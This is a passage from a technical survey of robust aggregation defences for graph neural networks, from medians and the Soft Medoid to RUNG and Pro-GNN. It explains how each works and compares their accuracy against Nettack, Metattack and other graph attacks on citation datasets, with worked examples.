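The trimmed mean discards a fraction $\alpha$ of the values at each end and averages the rest. Its breakdown point is $(\lfloor\alpha n\rfloor+1)/n$, since an attacker needs one more extreme value than the trimmed mean discards at either end. Neither the median nor the trimmed mean uses the GCN's degree weights.

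The experiments used $\alpha=0.45$, so the trimmed mean keeps only the middle one or two values whenever $n$ is 10 or less, which makes it identical to the median. Most nodes in these graphs have fewer than ten neighbours, and the two versions unsurprisingly performed almost equally well.

Although the median version discards most of the values, it was 0.1 to 1.2 points more accurate than the GCN on clean versions of Cora, Cora-ML, Citeseer and Pubmed. Chen and colleagues then ran Nettack as an evasion attack on 1,000 random test nodes, with one to five edge changes per node. They combined the results into a score that gives more weight to attacks with more edge changes. Rescaled to a percentage, the score for direct attacks on Cora was 14% for the GCN, 19% for RGCN and 31% for the median. For indirect attacks, it was 63% for the GCN and 77% for the median.

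The median roughly doubled the GCN's score under direct attack, but most of the targets were still misclassified. The attack was also a transfer attack that was not adapted to the median.

### The Soft Medoid

A median is awkward inside a neural network. Training works by passing gradients back through every operation, and a median passes them only to the value it selects. Geisler, Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation*, tried a differentiable median based on approximate sorting and found it too slow. They turned to the medoid, which is the input vector with the smallest total distance to all the others, and replaced the hard choice of one vector with a weighted average:

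$$t(X)=\sum_i s_i x_i,\qquad s_i=\frac{\exp\big(-\tfrac1T\sum_j\|x_j-x_i\|\big)}{\sum_q\exp\big(-\tfrac1T\sum_j\|x_j-x_q\|\big)}.$$

This is the Soft Medoid. A vector close to most of the others gets a large weight and a remote one gets almost none. The temperature $T$ controls how sharply the weights fall. As $T$ approaches zero the result approaches the medoid, and as $T$ grows it approaches the plain mean. For the values 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and $-8$, the total distances are 9.2, 9.2, 9.4 and 27.0, which give these results:

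| Temperature | near 0 | 1 | 10 | 100 | very large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Medoid | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.52 | $-0.96$ | $-1.25$ |

Geisler and colleagues proved that the breakdown point is about one half at every finite temperature, even though the mean is the limiting case. A simplified version of the argument puts $c$ genuine points at zero and $b$ false points together at distance $p$. The total distance from a false point to the others is $cp$, and from a genuine point it is $bp$. The weight of a false point relative to a genuine one is therefore

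$$\exp\Big(-\frac{(c-b)\,p}{T}\Big).$$

If the genuine points are in the majority, this ratio shrinks exponentially as $p$ grows, while the false value grows only in proportion to $p$, so their product goes to zero.

The same argument shows that a breakdown point guarantees little. At $T=100$, moving the false value from $-8$ to $-8{,}000$ changes the Soft Medoid from $-0.96$ to $1.00$, because $-8{,}000$ gets no weight while $-8$ gets enough to make the estimate negative. An attacker who can only connect existing nodes is limited to moderate values.

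When Geisler and colleagues tested the Soft Medoid with an enlarged neighbourhood on Cora-ML, lowering the temperature reduced clean accuracy from 82.3% at $T=1$ to 79.5% at $T=0.5$ and 77.0% at $T=0.2$. The hard medoid, which uses one neighbour's vector and ignores the rest, scored 72.4%. Certified robustness was highest at about $T=0.2$.

To keep the edge weights $a_j$ of a GCN, Geisler and colleagues multiply each distance by $a_j$ and each $s_i$ by $a_i$, then rescale so that the total weight stays the same. The guarantee then requires the false neighbours to have less than half of the total *weight*, rather than less than half of the edges. For example, suppose a node has four genuine neighbours with nine edges each, and an attacker connects it to three nodes that then have two edges each. Leaving out the factor that all terms share, the genuine weight, including the node's own, is $4/\sqrt{10}+1/\sqrt8\approx1.62$,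 and the false weight is $3/\sqrt3\approx1.73$, so three false values out of eight have most of the weight. Nettack tends to choose new neighbours with few edges, which also helps the attacker here.

### The Soft Median

The Soft Medoid compares every pair of neighbours, so its cost grows with the square of their number. Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, replaced these comparisons with a single reference point, the dimension-wise median $\bar x$:

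$$t(X)=\sum_i s_ix_i,\qquad s=\mathrm{softmax}\Big(-\frac{c}{T\sqrt r}\Big),\qquad c_i=\|\bar x-x_i\|,$$

where $r$ is the number of dimensions. The result is the Soft Median. It is still a weighted average, so gradients reach every neighbour, and it has the same breakdown point as the Soft Medoid. In the running example it gives about 1.00 at $T=1$, closer to the average of the three genuine values than the median itself. Its cost grows only linearly with the number of neighbours, and Geisler and colleagues ran it on a citation graph with 111 million nodes.

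### Why nodes with few neighbours are the weak spot

All of these guarantees depend on the number of neighbours. A node with $d$ neighbours contributes $d+1$ genuine values, counting its own. If the attacker inserts $d$ edges, the corrupted fraction is

$$\frac{d}{2d+1},$$

which is just under one half for every $d$. One more edge makes it exactly one half, and the guarantee is gone. The average degree is about 4.1 in Cora and 5.7 in Cora-ML, so five to seven edges are enough at a typical node, and two are enough at a paper with a single neighbour. The budget that Zügner and colleagues gave Nettack, the target's degree plus two, is already past this point at every node.

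The attacker may not even need that many. Suppose a paper and its four neighbours have the values $-0.3$, 0.4, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.2, where the $-0.3$ comes from a genuine citation to another field. The attacker inserts neighbours with the value $-8$:

| Inserted edges | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted fraction | 0% | 17% | 29% | 38% | 44% | 50% |
| Mean | 0.64 | $-0.80$ | $-1.83$ | $-2.60$ | $-3.20$ | $-3.68$ |
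| Median | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.05 | $-0.30$ | $-4.15$ |

The mean changes sign after one inserted edge and the median after four. The median doesn't break down until the fifth edge, but the paper has already changed class by then. Every two insertions move the median one place down the ranking of genuine values. After $d$ insertions it equals the lowest of them, so one genuine neighbour from the wrong class can then decide the outcome.

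Neighbours from another class are common. *Graph Representation Learning via Adaptive Expectile Aggregation* (Zhu and Lan, 2026) lists Cora's homophily as 0.81. If each edge independently had that chance of joining two papers of the same class, 57% of papers with four neighbours would have at least one neighbour from another class. Robust aggregation relies on homophily, as the GCN does, because it treats the majority of a neighbourhood as right.

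### Enlarging the neighbourhood

Geisler and colleagues dealt with low degrees by running the Soft Medoid on a different graph. Graph diffusion replaces the adjacency matrix with

$$\Pi=\alpha\big(I-(1-\alpha)D^{-1}A\big)^{-1},$$

where $D$ holds the degrees. Row $i$ of $\Pi$ describes a random walk that starts at node $i$ and stops with probability $\alpha$ before each step, and $\Pi_{ij}$ is the chance that it stops at node $j$. Nodes several steps away therefore get some weight. With $\alpha=0.15$ and the 64 largest weights per node on Cora-ML, a paper with four neighbours can have dozens of values to aggregate.

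Geisler and colleagues suggest that a robust estimator with only a few values has trouble telling genuine ones from outliers. Diffusion supplies more values, which should help, but the attacker does not necessarily need more edges, because a random walk that crosses a false edge continues into the region behind it. Suppose the genuine and false neighbours lead to regions of the same shape, which connect only through the target. If the attacker adds $m$ edges to the target's $d$ genuine ones, each departure from the target uses a false edge with probability $m/(m+d)$. The false region's share of the weight outside the target is then also $m/(m+d)$, the same as without diffusion, so the attacker still needs more than $d$ edges for a majority.

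Geisler and colleagues later compared the pieces on Cora-ML. They computed a PGD attack with a budget of 10% of the edges against a plain GCN and transferred the changed graph to the other models:

| Model | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| GCN | 82.7% | 66.2% |
| RGCN | 81.9% | 67.1% |
| GCN with diffusion | 84.2% | 67.9% |
| Soft Medoid with diffusion | 81.9% | 75.9% |
| Soft Median with diffusion | 82.4% | 75.8% |

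Diffusion alone adds 1.7 points under attack, and replacing the average with a Soft Median adds another 7.9. The comparison doesn't include a Soft Median without diffusion, so we can't tell how much of the second gain depends on the larger neighbourhood. Combining diffusion with a robust estimator also slows training. On Cora-ML, one epoch took 211 milliseconds for the Soft Medoid with diffusion and 5 milliseconds for a plain GCN.

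### GNNGuard's weight for each edge

A median compares a neighbour with the rest of the neighbourhood. GNNGuard, which Zhang and Zitnik published in 2020, compares it with the node that receives its representation. The weight of an edge depends on the cosine similarity of the representations at its two ends,

$$\cos(h_i,h_j)=\frac{h_i\cdot h_j}{\|h_i\|\,\|h_j\|},$$

and GNNGuard removes the edge if the similarity is too low.

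GNNGuard fixes the main flaw in RGCN's discount, which is that it depends only on the neighbour. In GNNGuard, a paper that is clearly about theory can keep a high weight on its edges to other theory papers and get a low weight on a false edge to a paper about neural networks.

The rule also has no breakdown point in the number of edges, at least in the first layer, because the similarity between two papers' own features stays the same however many false edges the attacker inserts. The comparison is less reliable from the second layer on, because the target's representation already includes the influence of any false neighbours that the first layer didn't filter out.

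GNNGuard depends entirely on feature smoothness, the tendency of linked nodes to have similar features. It will drop a genuine citation between papers with different vocabularies, and keep a false one to a paper of the wrong class that uses similar words. The rule doesn't limit how much harm a false neighbour can do once it passes the similarity test.

### ElasticGNN and the pull of an edge

ElasticGNN, by Liu and colleagues (2021), arrives at something like a median from another direction. It first computes a representation $f_i^{(0)}$ for each node from its own features, and then looks for representations $f_i$ that minimise

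$$\frac12\sum_i\|f_i-f_i^{(0)}\|_2^2+\lambda_1\sum_{(i,j)}\Big\|\frac{f_i}{\sqrt{d_i}}-\frac{f_j}{\sqrt{d_j}}\Big\|_p+\lambda_2\sum_{(i,j)}\Big\|\frac{f_i}{\sqrt{d_i}}-\frac{f_j}{\sqrt{d_j}}\Big\|_2^2.$$

The first sum keeps each node close to its own features. The other two run over the edges and penalise differences between joined nodes, with $p$ equal to 1 or 2. Each layer of the network carries out one step of an algorithm for this minimisation.

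The effect of an edge depends on how its penalty grows with the difference $y$ between its two ends. A squared penalty $y^2$ has slope $2y$, so the most dissimilar neighbours pull hardest, and the solution behaves like a mean. An unsquared, or L1-type, penalty has slope 1 at every distance, so a false neighbour pulls no harder than a genuine one, and the solution behaves like a median.

Hou, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation*, use this view to connect several defences. They show that the GCN corresponds to the squared penalty, and argue that the Soft Median and ElasticGNN both approximately solve L1-type problems. In their tests, the two performed about equally well despite their different architectures.

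### RUNG

Hou and colleagues then argue that L1-type estimators share a weakness they call estimation bias. Each false neighbour's influence is limited but never disappears, so the total grows as the attacker inserts more edges. The table of medians above shows this effect, with the result falling from 0.90 to $-0.30$ although no single insertion moves it far.

They illustrated this with artificial two-dimensional data, scattering the genuine points around $(0,0)$ and the outliers around $(8,8)$. The L1 estimate drifted further from the true centre as the outliers' share of the total rose from 15% to 30% to 45%.

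Their remedy, RUNG (Robust Unbiased Aggregation), replaces the L1 penalty with the minimax concave penalty, which statisticians developed to reduce the same bias in regression:

$$\rho_\gamma(y)=\begin{cases}y-\dfrac{y^2}{2\gamma}&\text{if }y<\gamma,\\[2mm]\dfrac{\gamma}{2}&\text{if }y\ge\gamma.\end{cases}$$

The penalty's slope is $1-y/\gamma$ up to the threshold $\gamma$ and zero beyond it. Small differences count almost as much as they do under L1, and a neighbour further away than $\gamma$ has no influence. With this penalty, the estimate for the artificial data stayed near the true centre at all three proportions of outliers. When outliers made up more than 50% of the data, the estimate moved to their centre, as any estimator that follows the majority would.

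RUNG minimises

$$\sum_{(i,j)}\rho_\gamma(y_{ij})+\lambda\sum_i\|f_i-f_i^{(0)}\|_2^2,\qquad y_{ij}=\Big\|\frac{f_i}{\sqrt{d_i}}-\frac{f_j}{\sqrt{d_j}}\Big\|_2.$$

An ordinary network computes $f_i^{(0)}$ from each node's own features, and ten aggregation layers follow. Each layer has three steps:

1. It computes the difference $y_{ij}$ across every edge from the current representations.
2. It gives the edge the weight $W_{ij}=\max(0,\,1/y_{ij}-1/\gamma)$.
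3. It replaces each node's representation with a weighted average of its neighbours' representations and its own starting value:

$$f_i\leftarrow\frac{\displaystyle\sum_jW_{ij}\frac{f_j}{\sqrt{d_id_j}}+\lambda f_i^{(0)}}{\displaystyle\sum_j\frac{W_{ij}}{d_i}+\lambda},$$

where both sums run over the neighbours of node $i$. With $\gamma=2$, an edge with difference 0.5 gets weight 1.5, an edge with difference 1 gets 0.5, and an edge with difference 2 or more gets zero. Under the L1 penalty the weight would be $1/y$, which is still 0.125 at a difference of 8. Multiplied by that difference, it gives the constant pull of 1.

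The method belongs to a family called iteratively reweighted least squares, which solves a hard problem as a series of weighted averages. The plain version needs a step size that depends on the graph and on the changing weights, and Hou and colleagues found that a large step makes it unstable while a small one makes it slow. They avoid the choice by approximating the matrix of second derivatives by its diagonal, which leads to the denominator above. They prove that the total penalty never rises from one layer to the next, as long as an edge's weight does not increase with its difference. (The theorem is printed with this condition reversed, but the proof uses it in the correct form.)

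Even if the total penalty never rises from one step to the next, it may not reach its global minimum, and here that may be an advantage. For the same five genuine values, $-0.3$, 0.4, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.2, with the neighbours fixed, no term for the node's own features and $\gamma=2$, the penalty has a local minimum at 0.9 however many neighbours with the value $-8$ the attacker adds. But with four such neighbours, the total penalty is 5.65 at 0.9 and 5.00 at $-8$, because the false values are identical while the genuine ones differ. The global minimum is then at $-8$, even though most of the values are still genuine. RUNG has a good chance of staying at the minimum among the genuine values because it starts from the node's own features, so it depends on those features more than a median does.

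The threshold also protects only against distant neighbours, so outliers at $(8,8)$ are an easy case. A false neighbour closer than $\gamma$ keeps its influence.

### Clean accuracy and transferred attacks

Hou and colleagues tested all of these methods on Cora-ML with evasion attacks that they had computed against a two-layer GCN. RUNG-L1 is the same network as RUNG with the L1 penalty:

| Model | Clean | 5% changed | 20% changed | 40% changed |
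|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 65.0% | 65.0% | 65.0% | 65.0% |
| GCN | 85.0% | 76.0% | 62.1% | 49.8% |
| RGCN | 85.7% | 77.7% | 64.4% | 52.6% |
| GNNGuard | 83.1% | 79.9% | 74.8% | 69.9% |
| Soft Median | 85.0% | 81.8% | 73.0% | 60.4% |
| ElasticGNN | 85.9% | 81.9% | 73.3% | 63.6% |
| RUNG-L1 | 85.8% | 82.3% | 75.1% | 67.1% |
| RUNG | 84.6% | 83.7% | 81.3% | 77.9% |

The comparison between RUNG-L1 and RUNG is the most informative because only the penalty differs. RUNG's new penalty lowers accuracy by 1.2 points on the clean graph but raises it by 10.8 points when the attacker changes 40% of the edges. The gap widens as the attacker changes more edges, which fits the claim that bias accumulates.

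Methods that can remove an edge completely do best against large transferred attacks. GNNGuard, for example, is less accurate than the Soft Median and ElasticGNN when 5% of edges are changed, but more accurate from 20% on. The Soft Median and ElasticGNN still give every false neighbour some weight, and at 40% both are less accurate than a model that ignores the graph.

On Citeseer, RUNG scored 74.3% on the clean graph and 74.1% with 40% of edges changed, while the GCN fell from 74.8% to 43.4%. Such a small drop suggests that RUNG removed almost all of the false edges. This is plausible for an attack designed against a GCN, because such an attack does the most damage by joining very dissimilar nodes and isn't designed to keep their differences below RUNG's threshold.

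RUNG did less well when the attacker could add nodes. Hou and colleagues used an attack called TDGIA to inject 100 new nodes into Citeseer, and RUNG's accuracy fell from 75.7% to 51.1%. The Soft Median's accuracy fell to 38.9% and the GCN's to 28.1%.

### Expectiles and retrieval

Some work from 2026 changes the aggregation step for other reasons and reports robustness as a further benefit. Zhu and Lan propose ExpectileGCN, which replaces the mean with an expectile. In each dimension, the expectile of the values $x_j$ is the number $u$ that minimises

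$$\sum_j w_j(x_j-u)^2,\qquad w_j=\begin{cases}\tau&\text{if }x_j>u,\\1-\tau&\text{if }x_j\le u.\end{cases}$$

At $\tau=0.5$ the expectile is the mean. A higher $\tau$ moves it towards the largest values, and a lower one towards the smallest. The network learns $\tau$ for each layer along with its other weights. Zhu and Lan focus mainly on heterophilous graphs, where classes may differ in the spread of their neighbours' values but not in the average. An expectile can pick up that difference.

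An expectile is not robust in the sense of the breakdown point, because its squared penalty lets a single value move the result without limit. With $\tau=0.9$, the values 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and $-8$ have an expectile of 0.68, which is fairly close to the first three values. Changing the $-8$ to $-80$ lowers the expectile to $-1.89$. Changing it to $+8$ raises the expectile to 6.25, much further from the other three values than the mean of 2.75. A choice of $\tau$ that reduces the influence of outliers on one side increases it on the other.

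Zhu and Lan tested robustness by adding Gaussian noise to the features, deleting random edges within classes and adding edges between classes, up to 60% of the original number. ExpectileGCN had the best average rank of six methods across 13 graphs, at 1.88, against 3.83 for the median GCN and 4.76 for the plain GCN. The edge changes resemble DICE, an attack that barely affected a GCN in Xu and colleagues' experiments, so the ranking is evidence of robustness to noise but not to an attacker who optimises the changes.

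Their clean results also show that robust aggregation can score lower than a GCN when homophily is low. On Texas, a small graph of web pages with a homophily of 0.11, the Soft Medoid scored 49.7% and the GCN 78.9%. On Roman-empire, with a homophily of 0.05, the scores were 41.1% and 68.2%. The median GCN did better than the GCN on both, so not all robust estimators have this problem. But when neighbours from other classes carry useful information, an estimator that discards unusual values may lose it.

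Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Message Passing as Retrieval for Text-Attributed Graph Learning*, go further and stop aggregating over the original edges. Their method, RTA, is for graphs whose nodes have texts. A language model encodes each node's text together with the texts, and where available the labels, of a few sampled neighbours. For each node, RTA then retrieves a fixed number of the most relevant nodes and aggregates over those, so a false edge no longer adds a value to the sum directly. A false edge can still do harm during encoding, because the false neighbour's text may become part of the target's description. Sampling only a few neighbours offers little protection against this at a node with few edges.

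Li and colleagues report improved robustness and prove that their use of labels reduces the influence of wrongly retrieved nodes on training. The proof does not bound what an attacker can achieve with a given number of edges. Since RTA builds a new graph from similarities between nodes, it has as much in common with structure learning as with a median.

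## How does Pro-GNN learn a graph and a classifier together?

Pro-GNN (short for Property GNN) keeps the GCN's weighted average but replaces the graph it averages over. It treats every entry of the adjacency matrix as an unknown number between 0 and 1, and learns these numbers at the same time as the classifier's weights. Jin, Ma and colleagues designed it for poisoning attacks on edges. They assume the defender has only the attacked graph, labels for some nodes, and node features that the attacker has not changed.

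Pro-GNN relies on assumptions about what real graphs look like, because the labels alone can't determine the graph. The largest component of Cora has about 3.1 million pairs of nodes, each with an unknown weight, but only about 250 labelled training nodes.

### What Metattack does to the adjacency matrix

One assumption concerns the singular values of the adjacency matrix. A singular value decomposition writes the matrix as a sum of simple patterns,

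$$A=\sum_k\sigma_k\,u_kv_k^\top,$$

where the singular value $\sigma_k\ge0$ is the strength of pattern $k$. The rank is the number of singular values above zero. In a graph made up of a few tight communities, the members of a community have similar neighbours and so similar rows in $A$, and a few strong patterns describe most of the matrix.

Jin, Ma and colleagues found that Metattack enlarges the singular values of the graph's adjacency matrix and quickly raises its rank. Deleting the attacker's edges from the attacked graph lowered the rank faster than deleting genuine ones. They also confirmed that Metattack tends to join nodes with very different features.

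Jin, Li and colleagues list the ranks before and after the attack:

| Rank of the adjacency matrix | Clean | 5% changed | 25% changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora (2,485 nodes) | 2,192 | 2,263 | 2,321 |
| Citeseer (2,110 nodes) | 1,778 | 1,850 | 1,888 |
| Polblogs (1,222 nodes) | 1,060 | 1,133 | 1,197 |

Even the clean Cora graph has 88% of the highest possible rank, so these graphs are not strictly low-rank. The low-rank assumption must mean, more loosely, that a few large singular values account for most of the adjacency matrix.

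A higher rank is also not a reliable sign of an attack. If two papers each have a single link, to the same third paper, their rows in $A$ are identical. A new link at either paper makes the rows differ and can raise the rank, whether or not it joins papers of different classes. The deletion test is better evidence because it compares false and genuine edges in the same graph. But Mujkanovic and colleagues later found that effective attacks on a plain GCN can also change the largest singular values, and they questioned whether suppressing the small ones is a sound defence.

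### The objective

Pro-GNN looks for a new adjacency matrix $S$ and GCN weights $\theta$ that minimise

$$\|A-S\|_F^2+\alpha\|S\|_1+\beta\|S\|_*+\lambda\,\mathrm{tr}(X^\top\hat LX)+\gamma\,\mathcal L_{\mathrm{GNN}}(\theta,S,X,y),$$

where $S$ must be symmetric with entries between 0 and 1. The defender chooses $\alpha$, $\beta$, $\lambda$ and $\gamma$.

The **closeness** term, $\|A-S\|_F^2$, is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of $S$ and those of the observed graph $A$. It reflects the assumption that the attacker changed only a small share of the edges. Because the differences are squared, weakening an edge slightly adds little to the sum, while removing it adds much more.

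The **sparsity** term, $\|S\|_1$, is the sum of all entries of $S$, since none is negative. It penalises weight equally on every edge. If closeness and sparsity were the only terms, the best weight for an existing edge would minimise $(1-s)^2+\alpha s$, which gives $s=1-\alpha/2$ for false and genuine edges alike. The sparsity term alone can therefore only weaken all existing edges equally. It is more useful for removing the many tiny weights that the low-rank term creates.

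**Low rank.** The nuclear norm $\|S\|_*$, the sum of the singular values of $S$, replaces the rank, which is a whole number and so gives an optimiser no useful gradient. If the loss contained only the closeness and nuclear norm terms, and the entries of $S$ had no limits, the best $S$ would be the given adjacency matrix with each singular value reduced by $\beta/2$, and those below $\beta/2$ set to zero.

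**Feature smoothness.** The fourth term measures how much features differ across edges:

$$\mathrm{tr}(X^\top\hat LX)=\frac12\sum_{i,j}S_{ij}\Big\|\frac{x_i}{\sqrt{d_i}}-\frac{x_j}{\sqrt{d_j}}\Big\|^2,\qquad d_i=\sum_jS_{ij}.$$

Here $\hat L$ is the normalised Laplacian, a matrix built from $S$ and its degrees. Multiplying out the square makes the effect clearer. If every node has some weight on its edges, the sum equals

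$$\sum_i\|x_i\|^2-\sum_{i,j}S_{ij}\frac{x_i\cdot x_j}{\sqrt{d_id_j}}.$$

The first part is constant. On Cora, $x_i\cdot x_j$ is the number of vocabulary words that two papers share, so minimising the term favours weight on edges between papers with many words in common. An edge between papers that share no words does not lower the term, and it raises the degrees of both papers, which reduces how much their other edges lower it. Halving every weight would leave the term unchanged, so the term mainly affects how weight is divided among edges.

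**Classification loss.** $\mathcal L_{\mathrm{GNN}}$ is the usual training loss of a two-layer GCN, with $S$ in place of $A$. Gradient steps on $S$ strengthen edges that help classify the labelled nodes and weaken edges that hurt. Jin, Ma and colleagues argue that this counters the attack directly, because the attacker is trying to raise the same loss. However, the defender can compute the loss only on the labelled nodes, while the attacker wants errors on the others.

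### The algorithm

The best graph depends on the classifier and the best classifier depends on the graph, so Pro-GNN improves them in turn. It starts with $S=A$ and random weights $\theta$, and then repeats five steps:

1. **Gradient step.** With $\theta$ fixed, it moves $S$ a small distance $\eta$ against the gradient of the three smooth terms:
$$S\leftarrow S-\eta\,\nabla_S\big(\|S-A\|_F^2+\gamma\mathcal L_{\mathrm{GNN}}+\lambda\,\mathrm{tr}(X^\top\hat LX)\big).$$
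2. **Singular-value shrinkage.** It decomposes $S$, subtracts $\eta\beta$ from every singular value, replaces negative results with zero, and multiplies the parts back together:
$$S\leftarrow U\,\mathrm{diag}\big(\max(\sigma_k-\eta\beta,\,0)\big)V^\top.$$
3. **Entry shrinkage.** It moves every entry of $S$ towards zero by $\eta\alpha$, and sets entries smaller than that to zero.
4. **Projection.** It averages $S$ with its transpose to make it symmetric, then sets negative entries to 0 and entries above 1 to 1.
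5. **Training.** With $S$ fixed, it trains the GCN for $\tau$ ordinary gradient steps.

The L1 and nuclear norms need their own steps because neither has a gradient at zero. An ordinary gradient method would tend to jump back and forth across zero, whereas shrinkage stops exactly there. Shrinking and clipping individual entries can raise the rank again after the nuclear norm step has lowered it, so the final $S$ is only approximately low-rank.

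Mujkanovic and colleagues describe the released code in detail. It follows the same sequence, and its main addition is momentum in the gradient step, which carries over part of the previous update.

### Shrinking the singular values

If the singular values are 5, 2 and 0.4 and the threshold $\eta\beta$ is 0.5, they become 4.5, 1.5 and 0. The strongest pattern loses a tenth of its strength, the next loses a quarter, and the weakest disappears, which lowers the rank from three to two.

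A small graph shows why this can weaken a false edge. Take two groups of three papers, with links between all the papers in a group and none between the groups. To keep the arithmetic simple, let each paper also have a link to itself. The adjacency matrix has two singular values above zero, both equal to 3. Now an attacker links one paper in the first group to one in the second. The singular values become 3.41, 2.73, 0.73 and 0.59, so a single edge has doubled the rank. After shrinkage by 0.5 they are 2.91, 2.23, 0.23 and 0.09, and the entries of the new matrix are:

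| Pair of papers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The false edge | 1 | 0.61 |
| Genuine edges that touch the false edge | 1 | 0.86 |
| Other genuine edges | 1 | 0.80 |
| A paper on the false edge and the other group's remaining papers | 0 | 0.14 |

The false edge loses the most weight because it does not fit the pattern of the two groups. The calculation uses no features or labels, so this part of Pro-GNN works on Polblogs, where the nodes have no features. For the same reason, the calculation would weaken a real citation just as much if it were the only link between two fields.

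The last row shows that shrinkage has the side effect of spreading some weight to four pairs of papers that had no edge. In a large graph this happens to many pairs, and the matrix fills up with small numbers.

In practice the singular values shrink much more gradually. Mujkanovic and colleagues list a step size of $\eta=0.01$ among the original settings. The largest $\beta$ in Jin, Ma and colleagues' sensitivity tests was 5, so each update at that step size would subtract only 0.05 from the singular values.

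### How a dissimilar edge loses weight

To follow one edge through the other steps, leave out the nuclear norm and the classification loss. Let $\eta=0.1$ and $\alpha=0.1$, and suppose that the smoothness term, including $\lambda$, pushes down with a constant slope of 1.5 on a false edge between dissimilar papers and 0.1 on a genuine edge. (In the full method the slopes change as the degrees change.) Each update is then

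$$s\leftarrow s-0.1\,\big(2(s-1)+\text{slope}\big)-0.01,$$

where the final 0.01 is the entry shrinkage. Both edges start with weight 1:

| Updates | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False edge | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Genuine edge | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.90 |

The false edge's weight falls quickly at first and then more slowly, because the closeness term pulls it back harder the further it gets from 1. The weight settles at 0.20. Removing the edge completely would require a combined slope of at least 2 from the other terms.

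Pro-GNN therefore tends to weaken suspicious edges without deleting them, and many weakened edges together can still have a significant effect. Unlike a median, the GCN applied to $S$ does not limit the influence of a suspicious edge that keeps its weight.

### Results against Metattack in 2020

Jin, Ma and colleagues trained each model on 10% of the nodes, validated on another 10% and tested on the rest, averaging the results over ten runs. Metattack changed up to 25% of the edges before training. On Pubmed, they used an approximate version of the attack to save memory and time. The comparison included two simpler defences that clean the graph before training: GCN-Jaccard, which deletes edges between nodes with dissimilar features, and GCN-SVD, which keeps only the largest singular values.

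| Accuracy | Cora | Citeseer | Polblogs | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Clean graph* | | | | |
| GCN | 83.5% | 72.0% | 95.7% | 87.2% |
| Pro-GNN | 83.0% | 73.3% | – | 87.3% |
| Pro-GNN without smoothness | 83.4% | 73.3% | 93.2% | 87.3% |
| *25% of edges changed* | | | | |
| GCN | 47.5% | 56.9% | 49.2% | 75.5% |
| RGCN | 50.5% | 55.4% | 56.0% | 68.0% |
| GCN-SVD | 52.1% | 57.2% | 48.7% | 82.7% |
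| GCN-Jaccard | 60.8% | 59.9% | – | 83.7% |
| No graph | 62.1% | 63.8% | 51.8% | 84.1% |
| Pro-GNN without smoothness | 56.5% | 66.4% | 63.2% | 86.7% |
| Pro-GNN | 69.7% | 69.0% | – | 86.8% |

This was a strong result by the standards of 2020. Pro-GNN was the only defence in the comparison that beat the model without a graph on all three citation networks at this level of attack, and it lost almost no accuracy on their clean graphs. On Polblogs, the version without smoothness lost 2.5 points on the clean graph, but with 5% of the edges changed it scored 93.3%, compared with 73.1% for the GCN.

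Pro-GNN's margin over the GCN overstates the benefit of learning the graph, though. Pro-GNN beat the GCN by about 22 points on Cora, but a defender could have gained about 15 of those by classifying nodes without the graph. The learned graph added the other 7.6 points on Cora, and only 2.6 on Pubmed.

RGCN did poorly in this comparison. On Pubmed it was less accurate than the plain GCN at every level of attack. With 5% of edges changed, RGCN reached 81.1% and the GCN 83.1%, and with 25% changed, RGCN reached 68.0% and the GCN 75.5%. On Cora, RGCN was only three points ahead of the GCN with 25% of edges changed. Jin, Ma and colleagues report tuning RGCN's number of hidden units but don't mention tuning $\gamma$, the strength of its discount, so a better setting may exist.

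Such rankings can also change a lot between experiments. Jin, Li and colleagues ran Metattack on Citeseer at the same 25% attack rate, with the same proportions of training and test nodes. RGCN scored 67.2% and the GCN 44.3%, so RGCN won by 23 points instead of losing by 1.6. GCN-Jaccard scored 72.5%, higher than Pro-GNN's 69.0% in the other paper, although the two experiments may have used different attacked graphs. The table by Jin, Li and colleagues probably contains a copying error, because RGCN's five results on attacked versions of Polblogs are identical to GAT's on Citeseer.

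Jin, Ma and colleagues also tested Pro-GNN against Nettack and against randomly added edges. The Nettack targets all had more than ten neighbours, as in the original RGCN experiments. With one to five changes per target, Pro-GNN was the most accurate method in most cases. On Citeseer with five changes, it beat the GCN by 23 points and the next best defence by 11. It was also the most accurate when they added random edges, up to as many as the graph already had.

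The most direct evidence for the mechanism is that, on Pubmed and Polblogs after Metattack, the attacker's edges had much smaller learned weights in $S$ than the genuine edges. This shows that the method can separate the two when the attacker doesn't try to hide the difference. None of these attacks took Pro-GNN into account, and later attacks designed against it did more damage.

### Which terms matter

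To see what each term contributes, Jin, Ma and colleagues kept one of the four parameters and set the other three to zero. On Cora and Citeseer, the nuclear norm alone did better than any other single term. Feature smoothness alone was also much better than a plain GCN. Sparsity alone made little difference under small attacks but helped under large ones. This is expected because the sparsity term weakens all edges equally, which helps once the graph does more harm than good.

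The classification loss alone worked better under small attacks and got worse as the attacker changed more edges, probably because the labelled nodes provide information about only a small part of the graph. That may be enough to correct a few bad edges but not hundreds.

A separate test on Cora, with 10% of edges changed, varied each parameter in the full method. A suitable $\beta$ raised accuracy by more than ten percent compared with $\beta=0$. Pro-GNN scored 79.0% in this setting and the plain GCN 70.4%, so without the nuclear norm the other terms would have gained little or nothing over the GCN at those settings. Too large a $\beta$ reduced accuracy, and large values of $\alpha$ or $\lambda$ hurt it badly. At the extreme, large values of $\alpha$ or $\lambda$ push all the edge weights to zero and leave no graph.

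The smoothness term helps most when the attack is large and the features are informative. On Cora, removing it made no real difference with 5% of edges changed (accuracy was 82.8% without it and 82.3% with it), but lowered accuracy by 13 points with 25% changed. On Pubmed, removing it had almost no effect at any attack level. On a heterophilous graph, the term could weaken many genuine edges.

### Does it help to learn both together?

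A simpler version of the method learns $S$ without the classification loss and then trains a GCN on the result. Jin, Ma and colleagues compared this two-stage version with the joint one on Cora:

| Edges changed by Metattack | 5% | 15% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, no defence | 76.6% | 65.1% | 47.5% |
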